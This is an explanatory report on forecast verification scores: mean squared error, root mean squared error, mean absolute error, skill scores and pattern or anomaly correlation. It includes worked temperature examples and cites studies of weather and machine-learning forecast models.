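# Choosing forecast scores: mean squared error, root mean squared error and pattern correlation

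## What a forecast score compares

Forecast verification means checking forecasts against what later happened. *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972) observed that people have argued over how to do this for as long as they have made routine weather forecasts. Meteorologists have since done much of the work on verification, but their methods suit any numerical forecast, such as one of river levels or share prices.

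The comparison usually produces a score, a single number that summarises many forecasts. Three scores are especially common for continuous quantities such as temperature or pressure. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between forecast and observation, and root mean squared error (RMSE) is its square root. Pattern correlation measures how closely the forecast highs and lows line up with the observed ones, regardless of their size.

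*Forecast verification*, an online guide by JWGFVR, a working group under the World Meteorological Organization, gives three reasons for verifying forecasts: to monitor their quality, to find out what is wrong with them, and to compare forecasting systems. The last two depend a good deal on which errors affect the score. In 1948, the meteorologist Glenn Brier warned against "the search for and insistence upon a single index", a line that Brooks and Doswell (1996) quote with approval in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*.

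### Pairs, lead times, series and maps

Each of these scores compares pairs of values. A pair consists of a forecast value, f, and the observed value, o, for the same place and time. The ten pairs below are daily temperatures in °C, which JWGFVR take from Stanski and colleagues (1989).

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, f | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
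| Observed, o | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Error, f − o | +6 | +2 | −3 | +2 | +4 | +3 | +1 | −2 | −4 | −1 |

A pair also has a lead time, the time between when the forecast is issued and the moment it is for. One observation can belong to many pairs with different lead times. *Forecast Error Growth*, a training page from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), shows six successive pressure forecasts for midnight on 24 October 2022, issued from 156 to 96 hours ahead, that differ in their details. Verifiers normally compute a separate score for each lead time because forecasts get worse as lead time increases, faster for some features than for others. By the same page's estimate, current models forecast small fronts well to about day 2, whole cyclones to about day 4 and the long planetary waves to about day 8. A forecast for day 6 may therefore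 well have the broad pattern right and most of the smaller features wrong.

The ten pairs in the table form a time series for one place over many days. A verifier can also take many places at one moment, so that the pairs make up a map, or pool many maps from different days. The arithmetic hardly changes, but the meaning does. In a time series, a high correlation means that the forecast had the warm and cold days in the right order. On a map, it means that the warm and cold regions were in the right places. Pooling gives a larger sample, but JWGFVR point out that it hides differences between regions or seasons and tilts the result towards whatever the sample contains most of. In this report, a trajectory is the sequence of values, or of whole maps, that a system passes through over time.

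### Level, amplitude, timing and shape

Three statistics describe how two trajectories differ. The bias, b, is the mean of the forecasts minus the mean of the observations, so a positive b for temperature means the forecasts were too warm on average. The amplitude ratio, λ, is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the observations. Standard deviation measures how far values typically stray from their mean, and is calculated as the square root of the average squared departure from it. The correlation between forecast and observed values, R, runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line.

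Meteorologists often work with anomalies instead of raw values. An anomaly is a value minus its climatology, the long-run average for that place and season. If the climatology for the ten days above is 14 °C, as JWGFVR suppose, then day 1 had an observed anomaly of −15 °C and a forecast anomaly of −9 °C. Subtracting the climatology removes well-known differences between places and seasons. Almost any forecast for a temperate city will have July warmer than January, so correlating the raw values gives misleadingly high results, as ECMWF (2015) cautioned in an appendix to its user guide.

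A forecast trajectory can go wrong in four ways. Its level is wrong if every day is forecast 3 °C too warm but the rises and falls are right. Its amplitude is wrong if it rises and falls on the right days but only between 14 and 18 °C, when the actual temperature ranged from 10 to 22 °C. Its timing is wrong if it predicts a cold front for Thursday that came through on Tuesday. Its shape is wrong if it predicts one long warm spell when there were two short ones with a frost in between.

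The bias b measures errors in level, and λ measures errors in amplitude. Timing and shape errors both lower R, so R alone cannot distinguish between them. On a map, the equivalent of a timing error is a placement error, such as a storm forecast with the right depth but a few hundred kilometres too far east.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the ten-day example |
|---|---|---|
| f, o | forecast and observed value in one pair | 5 °C and −1 °C on day 1 |
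| b | mean forecast minus mean observation | 15.0 − 14.2 = +0.8 °C |
| λ | standard deviation of forecasts divided by that of observations | 5.5 / 7.1 = 0.77 |
| R | correlation between forecasts and observations | 0.91 |

The bias is less than one degree even though the individual errors range from −4 to +6 °C, because warm and cold errors cancel in the average. In Brooks and Doswell's extreme example, five forecasts that are 20 °F too warm and five that are 20 °F too cold have the same mean error as ten perfect forecasts. In the ten-day example, λ is more informative than the bias. It shows that the forecasts moved only about three-quarters as much as the temperature did, which is consistent with the table of pairs, where the forecasts were too warm on the three coldest days and too cool on the three warmest.

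### Baselines and skill

An error of 3 °C may be a triumph in a changeable spring and a poor result in a settled summer. To allow for this, verifiers compare a forecast with a baseline that takes no expertise to produce. One such baseline is climatology, which means forecasting the long-run average every time. Another is persistence, which means forecasting that the latest observation will simply continue. An older version of the forecasting model can also serve, as DTC's *Attributes of Forecast Quality* notes. A skill score then expresses the result as a share of the possible improvement:

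skill score = (score of forecast − score of baseline) / (score of perfect forecast − score of baseline)

A perfect forecast has an MSE or RMSE of 0, so with either measure the skill score formula reduces to 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's error. A skill score of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it did as well as the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse. Negative scores have no lower limit with these measures.

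The choice of baseline can greatly change how good a forecast looks. Brooks and Doswell scored 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City from 1993 and 1994. Persistence had an RMSE of 9.16 °F, and the human forecasters at the local National Weather Service office had an RMSE of 3.80 °F, an improvement of 58%. But the forecasters had guidance from two statistical systems that each corrected the output of a weather model. The plain average of those two systems had an RMSE of 4.04 °F, and the human forecasts improved on it by only about 6%. The 6% figure is more relevant for judging what the humans added.

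The usual rule is to compare against the more accurate naive forecast, since it is harder to beat. In the ten-day example, that is persistence, by a small margin. Its MSE over days 2 to 10 is 27.7 (in squared degrees), against 31.4 for climatology (a constant 14 °C) and 7.1 for the actual forecasts, which gives skill scores of 0.74 against persistence and 0.77 against climatology. At long lead times, climatology is more accurate. Today's weather then has no connection with the weather on the target date, so the error of persistence combines two unrelated departures from the average, while the error of climatology includes only the target date's. ECMWF showed that the RMSE of persistence levels off at √2 times that of climatology, or about 41% higher. A weighted combination of the two is more accurate than either alone, but *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards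 of reference* found that this long-known result had made little difference to how people verify forecasts.

### Single values, ensembles and probabilities

The pairs above need a forecast that consists of one number, such as 17 °C at noon on Friday. Forecasting centres now also produce ensembles, which are sets of forecasts, called members, that start from slightly different initial conditions and so drift apart. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* treats the spread among the members as an indication of how predictable the atmosphere is at the time. The average of the members at each place and time is the ensemble mean, which a verifier can score like any other single-valued forecast.

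The ensemble mean need not resemble any member of the ensemble. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* describes an ensemble in which every member has an intense low-pressure system with gale-force winds, each in a different position. Their mean has one shallow, spread-out depression and weak winds, which none of the members predicted. Yet beyond the short range, the ensemble mean is generally more accurate than the control, the member that starts from the centre's best estimate of the present state.

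The Oklahoma City data show a small version of the same effect. Averaging the forecasts from the two statistical systems lowered the RMSE to 4.04 °F, from 4.48 and 4.37 °F for the systems separately. However, the average predicted fewer large temperature changes. The high temperature changed by roughly 20 °F or more from the previous day on 42 days. The better of the two systems forecast changes of that size 34 times, compared with 24 times for the average.

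A probability forecast gives the chance of an event instead of a single value. It might give a 30% chance of frost, for example because 15 of 50 ensemble members have frost. Probability forecasts have their own scores. The best known is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

### What stands in for the truth

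Instruments don't cover every point on the globe, so for maps the observed value o usually comes from an analysis. A forecasting centre makes an analysis by taking a short-range forecast that started from the previous one and adjusting it to closely match the latest observations, allowing for the uncertainty in both. As ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation explains, the result is the best available estimate of the state of the atmosphere and the starting point of the next forecast. A reanalysis repeats this process for past decades with one fixed, modern system. The most widely used reanalysis is ECMWF's ERA5, which goes back to 1940. According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), most of the machine-learning weather models now available were trained on it.

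The "truth" in many forecast scores is partly model output. If a centre scores its model against its own analysis, the forecast and the analysis may share some of the model's errors, which then cancel in f − o. This probably matters most where observations are sparse, because the analysis relies more on the model there. ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* partly addresses the problem by requiring most scores to be computed against both analyses and observations, though it requires anomaly correlation only against analyses.

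Observations have errors too, both from the instruments and from using a single rain gauge to estimate the average over a grid square. JWGFVR concede that verifiers mostly ignore such errors, "rightly or wrongly", but think this is acceptable as long as the errors are much smaller than those of the forecast. That assumption is safer at five days' lead time than at six hours, when forecast errors are usually smaller.

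### Consistency, quality and value

These scores measure how well forecasts match events, which is only one sense in which a forecast can be good. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happened. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

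A list of forecast-observation pairs can show only quality, not consistency or value. Brooks and Doswell acknowledged this limit in their own study, because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements and had not studied the users. Quality and value can differ widely in either direction. JWGFVR imagine a detailed model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Most standard scores would rate the forecast as poor, yet it could be very useful to someone writing a public warning. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but hardly any value. Single-valued forecasts also raise a problem of consistency, because a forecaster who is unsure but gives one number leaves out part of what he or she believes. Murphy called the habit of ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" (quoted by Brown in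 *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*).

Quality has several aspects, which Murphy called attributes. JWGFVR list nine and Brooks and Doswell count ten, but four are enough for the scores considered here. Bias, measured by b, is the agreement between the mean forecast and the mean observation. Association, measured by R, is the strength of the linear relationship between forecasts and observations. Accuracy, measured by MSE and RMSE, is the agreement between individual forecasts and observations. Skill is accuracy relative to a baseline. Amplitude, measured by λ, is not among the four. The closest of the other attributes is sharpness, the tendency to predict extreme values, but sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas λ compares their variability with that of the observations.

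A forecast can do well on one attribute and badly on another. Someone who forecasts the annual average high temperature every day has no bias over the year but is very inaccurate in January and July. Brooks and Doswell remark that someone whose forecasts are always 10 °F too warm may be more accurate than the first forecaster, despite having a large bias. Even two measures of the same attribute can disagree. Of the two statistical systems in Oklahoma City, one had the smaller mean absolute error (3.35 against 3.38 °F) but the larger RMSE (4.48 against 4.37 °F), because squaring gives extra weight to large errors. The differences are small enough that a user might reasonably call the two systems equal.

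Disagreements between scores matter more when someone has to choose a forecast to act on. Murphy reported that the relationship between forecast quality and value is nonlinear, and that it may not even be monotonic if the different aspects of quality are ignored. A forecasting system can improve on one measure of quality and become less valuable to its users.

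## Mean squared error and root mean squared error

For n pairs of forecasts and observations, the formula for mean squared error is

MSE = [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (fₙ − oₙ)²] / n

and RMSE = √MSE. The first five days of the temperature series above make a short worked example.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (°C) | +6 | +2 | −3 | +2 | +4 | 2.2 |
| Absolute error (°C) | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |
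| Squared error (°C²) | 36 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 13.8 |

The MSE is 13.8 squared degrees and the RMSE is √13.8, or 3.7 °C. The mean of the middle row, 3.4 °C, is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors. It is the main alternative to RMSE. Squares and absolute values are never negative, so warm and cold errors don't cancel as they do in the bias. Over all ten days the MSE is 10.0, the RMSE 3.2 °C and the MAE 2.8 °C.

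An average over a map needs weights because the cells of a regular latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles. A cell at 60° north has about half the area of one on the equator, so a plain average would count the polar regions too heavily. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for comparing machine-learning weather models, multiplies each squared error by a weight proportional to the area of its cell. The weights average 1, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

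### How squaring weights large errors

An error twice as large counts four times as much in the MSE. Day 1 accounts for 35% of the total absolute error in the table but 52% of the total squared error. This is enough to make MSE and MAE rank forecasts in opposite orders, as with these two sets of four errors:

| Forecast | Errors (°C) | MAE | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
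| B | 0, 0, 0, 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |

Forecast B is perfect three times out of four and has the smaller average error, but A has the lower MSE. Which forecast is better depends on how errors affect the user. A grower whose seedlings die if the forecast is more than 2 °C out would prefer A, while a heating company whose losses are proportional to the error would prefer B.

An exact formula connects the two measures. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a conference abstract on ocean forecasts, gives it as

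RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

For A the variance is zero, because all the errors are the same size. For B it is 1.08, and 0.36 + 1.08 = 1.44. The RMSE therefore depends on both the MAE and how much the errors vary in size, and a few very large errors increase that variation a great deal. The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and equals it only when all errors have the same size, as in A. It also cannot exceed √n times the MAE. It reaches that limit when a single pair has all the error, as in B, where the RMSE of 1.2 is √4 times the MAE of 0.6.

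### The forecast with the lowest expected error

Forecasters rarely know what will happen, but they may know roughly how likely the different outcomes are. Write Y for the unknown outcome, and m for its conditional mean, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, given everything the forecaster knows at the time. The error of any forecast x splits into two parts:

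x − Y = (x − m) + (m − Y)

Now square both sides and take the expected value, E, over the possible outcomes. The product of the two parts drops out, because x − m is a fixed number and m − Y averages to zero. What remains is

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − m)² + E[(Y − m)²]

The last term is the variance of the outcome, which the forecaster cannot change. The term before it is zero if x = m and positive otherwise, so the conditional mean is the only forecast that minimizes expected squared error. Because this holds for each case, forecasting the conditional mean every time also gives the lowest expected MSE over a whole series.

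The best forecast for absolute error is the median, the value with half the probability on either side. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the outcome will be above x. Raising x by a tenth of a degree then makes the error a tenth of a degree smaller with 70% probability and a tenth of a degree larger with at most 30%, so the expected error keeps falling as x rises until the chances are even. Gneiting (2009) sets out both results in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* as part of a general theory of which scores suit which forecasts.

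The difference matters most to a forecaster who is unsure between two outcomes. Say a storm will either miss a town, leaving 0 mm of rain, or hit it and leave 10 mm, with equal chances. The expected squared error of a forecast x is

½x² + ½(10 − x)² = (x − 5)² + 25

A forecast of 5 mm has an expected squared error of 25 mm², compared with 50 mm² for a forecast of 0 or 10 mm. Forecasting 5 mm therefore minimises the expected MSE, even though the forecaster is sure that this amount will not fall. The expected absolute error is 5 mm for every forecast from 0 to 10 mm, because every value in that range is a median. If the chance of no rain rises to 60%, the mean is 4 mm and the median is 0 mm. The best forecast is then 4 mm under MSE and 0 mm under MAE, although the forecaster's beliefs are the same in both cases.

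On a weather map, the conditional mean smears out storms just as an ensemble mean does. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), which introduced a model combining physics and machine learning, warns that this mean becomes "blurry and unphysical" at longer lead times. A later section covers how squared error rewards low-amplitude forecasts.

Gneiting used a simulation to show how misleading a score can be when it doesn't match what the forecaster was trying to predict. Three forecasters predicted a volatile daily asset value 100,000 times. The statistician knew the process that generated the values and forecast the true conditional mean each day. The optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05.

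| Forecaster | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist had a slightly lower MAE than the statistician, who knew everything there was to know about the process. The asset value was usually small and occasionally very large, so its median was less than half its mean, and the pessimist's constant happened to be closer on most days. A fourth forecaster, who used the statistician's knowledge to forecast the median, had a lower MAE of 0.86. Gneiting concluded that whoever asks for a forecast should either name the score in advance or say which feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean or a quantile.

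Squared error is not the only score for which the mean is the best forecast. Gneiting restates a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1971: under mild conditions, the scores with this property are exactly those of the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where y is the outcome, φ is a convex function (one that curves upwards) and φ′ is its slope. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives (x − y)². Apart from a constant factor, squared error is the only member of this family that depends solely on the difference between forecast and outcome. So anyone who wants forecasts of the mean, and thinks an error of 3 °C should count the same on a cold day as on a hot one, has to use squared error.

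### What the root changes

Taking the square root puts the score back in the units of the forecast. An MSE of 13.8 squared degrees is hard to interpret, but an RMSE of 3.7 °C is easy to compare with a thermometer reading. If the errors are unbiased and follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the RMSE is also their standard deviation, so about 68% of them are smaller than one RMSE and about 95% are smaller than two. In the ten-day example, seven of the ten errors are smaller than the RMSE of 3.2 °C.

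Mean squared error (MSE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) give the same ranking of forecasts on the same pool of cases, as Hodson (2022) notes in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*. RMSE is the square root of MSE, and the larger of two positive numbers always has the larger square root. A table with both scores for one pool therefore has no more information than a table with either.

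Percentage improvements do depend on which of the two scores is used. In the ten-day example, the skill score against persistence is 0.74 with MSE and 0.49 with RMSE. "Halving the error" is also ambiguous, because halving the RMSE cuts the MSE by three-quarters.

One practical advantage of MSE is that the values for periods of equal length average to the MSE for the whole period. The MSE was 13.8 for days 1 to 5 and 6.2 for days 6 to 10, and the average of the two is 10.0, the MSE for all ten days. The corresponding RMSEs, 3.71 and 2.49 °C, average 3.10 °C, slightly less than the ten-day RMSE of 3.16 °C.

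### Averaging before or after the root

That small gap can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose two forecasts of a temperature map have these MSEs on two dates:

| Forecast | MSE, date 1 | MSE, date 2 | Mean of the two RMSEs | Root of the mean MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 9.00 | 2.0 | 2.24 |
| Y | 4.41 | 4.41 | 2.1 | 2.10 |

X scores better than Y if the verifier takes the root for each date and then averages, but worse if the averaging comes first. X had one very good date and one bad one, and taking the root early reduces the influence of the bad one. By the same arithmetic as for MAE, the mean MSE equals the square of the mean RMSE plus the variance of the RMSEs across dates, which for X is 4 + 1 = 5. If every map had only one point, its RMSE would be an absolute error and the mean of the RMSEs would be the MAE. Taking the root before averaging over dates therefore moves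 the score part of the way from RMSE towards MAE.

Taking the square root also changes which forecast is best in expectation. We can treat a map as a point in a space with one dimension for each grid cell. If all grid cells have equal weight, the RMSE of a single map is proportional to the straight-line distance between the forecast point and the observed one. The forecast with the lowest expected distance is a multivariate version of the median, which Gneiting also discusses, and it generally differs from the mean.

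WeatherBench 2, ECMWF and the World Meteorological Organization average over dates before taking the square root, whereas the first WeatherBench averaged afterwards. The developers found that scores from the two versions differed by less than 2% on average. Pasche and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, also average before taking the root, and point out that the paper on GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, did not. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) still uses the older form, defining RMSE as the mean of the separate forecasts' RMSEs.

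A difference of 2% can matter, since the RMSEs of the two statistical systems in Oklahoma City were only 2.5% apart. Anyone comparing RMSEs from different papers should check the formulas before interpreting a gap of that size. For a single headline figure, averaging before taking the square root seems the better default, because the result ranks forecasts exactly as the pooled MSE does and has the conditional mean as its best forecast. The mean of the separate RMSEs is a reasonable measure of how large the error is on a typical date.

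### Normalising by the observed variability

Like a skill score, a normalised score accounts for how much the weather varied. Normalised RMSE divides the RMSE by the standard deviation of the observations, and normalised MSE divides the MSE by their variance. The ten-day forecasts have a normalised RMSE of 3.16 / 7.12 = 0.44 and a normalised MSE of 0.20. Forecasting the observed mean every day would give a value of 1 on either score, so a forecast that scores above 1 is worse than always forecasting the mean.

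Normalising does not change the ranking of forecasts of the same observations, because their scores all have the same divisor. It does matter when someone averages scores over several variables or regions, because the divisors then determine how much each variable or region counts. Without normalisation, pressure errors in pascals would far outweigh temperature errors in degrees.

"Normalised RMSE" can be calculated with different divisors, each defensible, but the results aren't comparable. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025), which proposes a new score for probabilistic weather forecasts, divides by the range of the observations, meaning the highest value minus the lowest. In the ten-day example the range is 25 °C, and the normalised RMSE drops from 0.44 to 0.13. The range depends on just two observations and can only widen as a record gets longer, so a forecaster's score may improve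 merely because the period included a heatwave. When training the part-physics weather model, its developers divided the errors by the standard deviation of the changes over 24 hours. For the ten days that is about 4.5 °C, which would make the result 0.71.

### The dispute over RMSE and mean absolute error

Squared error has long been the usual choice in meteorology. Gneiting counted 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that summarised forecast performance with an average error score. Of these, 58 used squared error or its root, and 8 used absolute error. Hodson traces the debate over whether to use squared or absolute error back through Gauss and Laplace to 1757.

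In *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, Willmott and Matsuura (2005) objected to the use of RMSE in climate research because it mixes the average size of the errors, how much their sizes vary, and the square root of the number of errors. In one of their examples, four errors always had an MAE of 2.0, but the RMSE ranged from 2.0 to 4.0 depending on how the total error was divided among them. They concluded that MAE is the more natural measure of average error and that comparisons between models should rely on it.

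They restated the case with Scott Robeson in a 2017 Eos article, *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*. They estimated monthly rainfall at rain gauges across South America from neighbouring stations and compared the estimates with the gauges' records. Stations with similar MAEs could have quite different RMSEs, and the gap was wider at some of the wetter stations near the equator. They argued that readers who mistake a published RMSE for the average error will think climate models are less accurate than they are. They also quoted the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong's advice, "Do not use Root Mean Square Error".

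In *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, Chai and Draxler (2014) had already replied to the earlier papers. They argued mainly that the four-error example only shows that RMSE and MAE are different, since one could equally hold the RMSE fixed and let the MAE vary. They then drew random Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. With only four errors, the RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 across five trials. With 100 or more, it was always within 5% of the true value, and the MAE settled at 0.8. Someone who knows the RMSE of unbiased Gaussian errors can therefore reconstruct their whole distribution.

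The simulation also resolves much of the concern about sample size. The upper limit on RMSE, √n times the MAE, rises with n, but for Gaussian errors the RMSE settles at about 1.25 times the MAE. The ratio can be higher for real errors. In an earlier study of nitrogen dioxide, Chai and colleagues found RMSEs of 1.63 to 2.29 times the MAE, which suggests many more extreme errors than in a Gaussian distribution.

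Willmott and his colleagues also objected that scores based on squares violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. In their example, with distances of 2, 3 and 4, the longest distance is less than the sum of the other two, but its square, 16, is more than the sum of their squares, 13. Chai and Draxler proved that RMSE obeys the rule, so the objection applies only to MSE. They also noted that squared errors are easier to differentiate than absolute errors, which helps when adjusting a model to reduce its errors. But they did not claim that RMSE is superior overall, and recommended using it together with MAE and other measures.

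Hodson, a hydrologist, thought both sides had left out the theoretical reason for choosing either score. Under a Gaussian distribution, the probability of an error e is proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. Multiplying the probabilities of many independent errors adds up the squares in the exponent, so the model with the smallest MSE makes the observations most probable. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and more extreme values. Its formula has |e| in place of e², so under that distribution the model with the smallest MAE makes the observations most probable. Hodson recounts that when Ronald Fisher proved squared error optimal for Gaussian errors in 1920, he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often worked better in practice, because real observations include outliers.

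Willmott and Matsuura are right that people misread RMSE. The ten-day forecasts were wrong by 2.8 °C on average, but a reader could mistake the RMSE of 3.2 °C for that average. Such misreadings don't support their further claim that comparing models by RMSE has no merit. If a 4 °C error does a user about four times as much harm as a 2 °C error, MSE ranks forecasts by the harm they do that user. MAE is the better match if the harm is only twice as great. MAE is also safer when the large errors probably come from faulty readings, but if they come from real storms that the forecast missed, it would be odd to choose a score because it gives them less weight.

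When the possible outcomes are distributed symmetrically, the mean and median coincide, so squared error and MAE have the same best forecast. The shape of the errors, which Hodson uses to choose between the scores, is then a good guide to which one makes better use of a limited sample. For skewed quantities such as rainfall, the choice of score changes what the forecaster should predict. Hodson suggests MAE as a reasonable first choice for variables like daily rain, which is often small and occasionally large. But if the chance of rain is 40% every day, the median is zero every day, and a forecaster with no other information gets the lowest expected MAE by never forecasting rain. A reservoir manager who added up a month of these forecasts would expect no water. The expected monthly total is the sum of the daily means, so squared error, for which the mean is the best forecast, suits this manager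 better despite the skewed distribution.

According to WeatherBench 2, RMSE heavily favours unrealistically smooth rainfall forecasts. ECMWF and the World Meteorological Organization instead routinely verify single-valued rain forecasts with a score that classifies each day as dry, light rain or heavy rain.

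## Pattern correlation and anomaly correlation

Unlike MSE and RMSE, pattern correlation ignores errors in level and amplitude. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between forecasts and observations:

R = Σ(f − f̄)(o − ō) / √[Σ(f − f̄)² × Σ(o − ō)²]

Here f̄ and ō are the means of the forecasts and the observations, and Σ is the sum over all pairs. The numerator is positive if the forecasts tend to be above their mean when the observations are above theirs. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. On a map, each term gets the same area weight as in the MSE.

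For the first five days of the temperature series, f̄ is 12.2 °C and ō is 10.0 °C.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f − f̄ | −7.2 | −2.2 | −3.2 | +2.8 | +9.8 | 0 |
| o − ō | −11 | −2 | +2 | +3 | +8 | 0 |
| Product | 79.2 | 4.4 | −6.4 | 8.4 | 78.4 | 164.0 |

The squares in the first two rows add up to 170.8 and 202, so R = 164 / √(170.8 × 202) = 0.88. Only day 3 lowers the numerator, because the forecast was below its mean and the observation was above its mean. Nearly all of the numerator comes from days 1 and 5, when the temperature was furthest from its mean.

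### Level and amplitude drop out

Suppose we replace every forecast f with a + cf, where a and c are constants. The mean becomes a + cf̄, so each departure from the mean becomes c(f − f̄). This multiplies the top of the fraction by c and the bottom by |c|, so R stays the same if c is positive and changes sign if c is negative.

With a = 20 and c = 0.1, for example, the replacement changes the five forecasts to 20.5, 21.0, 20.9, 21.5 and 22.2 °C. Their RMSE rises from 3.7 °C to 12.7 °C, but R is still 0.88. A forecast can therefore have a correlation of 1 and still be imperfect. As Taylor (2000) notes in *Summarizing Multiple Aspects of Model Performance in a Single Diagram*, a correlation of 1 means only that the forecast departures are a positive multiple of the observed ones.

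In *Evaluating the use of "goodness-of-fit" measures in hydrologic and hydroclimatic model validation*, Legates and McCabe (1999) compared three methods of estimating potential evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants would lose to the air if the supply were unlimited. The data were monthly values for Baton Rouge, Louisiana, from 1981 to 1983, with an observed standard deviation of 36 mm.

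| Method | Standard deviation (mm) | RMSE (mm) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornthwaite | 64 | 40 | 0.81 |
| Jensen–Haise | 54 | 25 | 0.93 |
| van Bavel | 33 | 14 | 0.93 |

The last two methods have the same correlation, although one has nearly twice the RMSE of the other. The Thornthwaite estimates have a fairly high correlation of 0.81, but their RMSE is above 36 mm, so repeating the observed mean every month would have been more accurate.

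If c is zero, the forecast is constant and the formula gives 0/0. *One2N* (2026), a paper on high-resolution machine-learning forecasts, treats the correlation as undefined when its denominator is zero. *WeatherBench 2* instead gives a forecast of climatology an anomaly correlation of zero. This convention doesn't follow from the formula, but it is sensible because a forecast that added small random departures to climatology would have an average correlation of about zero. MSE is defined even for constant forecasts.

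### How R responds to timing errors

A sinusoid, a smooth and regular wave, shows the effect of timing on its own. Let the observations be o = A sin(2πt/T), where t is time and T is the period, and let the forecast be a similar wave of amplitude B that arrives late by a time d. Writing φ for 2πd/T, the delay as an angle, the forecast is

f = B sin(2πt/T − φ) = B [sin(2πt/T) cos φ − cos(2πt/T) sin φ]

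Over a whole number of periods both waves have a mean of zero. The average of sin² is ½ and the average of sin × cos is 0, so the average product of f and o is ½AB cos φ. The standard deviations are A/√2 and B/√2, and their product is ½AB. Dividing gives

R = cos φ

R depends only on the timing error, not on the amplitudes. If highs and lows alternate with an eight-day period, a forecast that is one day late has R = cos 45° = 0.71. A two-day delay gives 0, and a four-day delay gives −1, because the forecast then has a high wherever there was a low. With a four-day period, a one-day delay gives 0. Similarly, a placement error of 500 km on a map gives 0.71 for waves 4,000 km long and 0 for waves 2,000 km long.

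Small timing errors barely reduce R. A three-hour delay in an eight-day wave leaves R above 0.99, but that delay could matter to someone who needs to know whether a front will arrive before or after the evening rush hour.

### Different calculations with the same name

Nothing in the formula determines which pairs go into the sums. Take these temperature anomalies (in °C) at three places on three days:

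| Day | North, observed | Centre, observed | South, observed | North, forecast | Centre, forecast | South, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −4 | −1 | +2 | −2 | +1 | +4 |
| Tuesday | −3 | 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Wednesday | −2 | +1 | +4 | −4 | −1 | +2 |

Relative to normal, every place warmed by a degree a day, but the forecast had them all cooling at that rate. The forecast got the differences between places exactly right. R is therefore 1 on each day's map and −1 over time at each place. Over all nine pairs it is 0.80, because the places differ more than the days do. These correlations measure different things, but an author could report any of them as "the pattern correlation".

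Published definitions of pattern correlation differ. Taylor used "pattern" in a general sense, "not restricted to spatial dimensions", with the average rainfall over India in each of the twelve months as the main example. Comeau, Giannakis and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting regional and pan-Arctic sea ice anomalies with kernel analog forecasting*, forecast total ice area, a single number for each month. They computed pattern correlation at each lead time over about 4,500 start dates, not over a map. *Graph neural network for colliding particles with an application to sea ice* (2026) applies the term to the predicted paths of ice floes. Mou, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Combining Stochastic Parameterized Reduced-Order Models with Machine Learning for Data Assimilation*, define pattern correlation twice, once over a time series and once over a map at a fixed time.

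Weather forecasters usually calculate the correlation across a map. ECMWF describes anomaly correlation, which is pattern correlation computed on anomalies, as a spatial correlation. Maps from many dates can be combined in two ways. *GraphCast* (2022) and *WeatherBench 2* calculate a correlation for each map and then average the results. PCMDI's *Taylor diagram primer*, a guide from a US climate-modelling programme, and the original *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) put all places and dates into the same sums. *Systematic Assessment of the Effects of Space Averaging and Time Averaging* (Li and Stechmann, 2022) instead correlates over time at each place and then averages over the globe.

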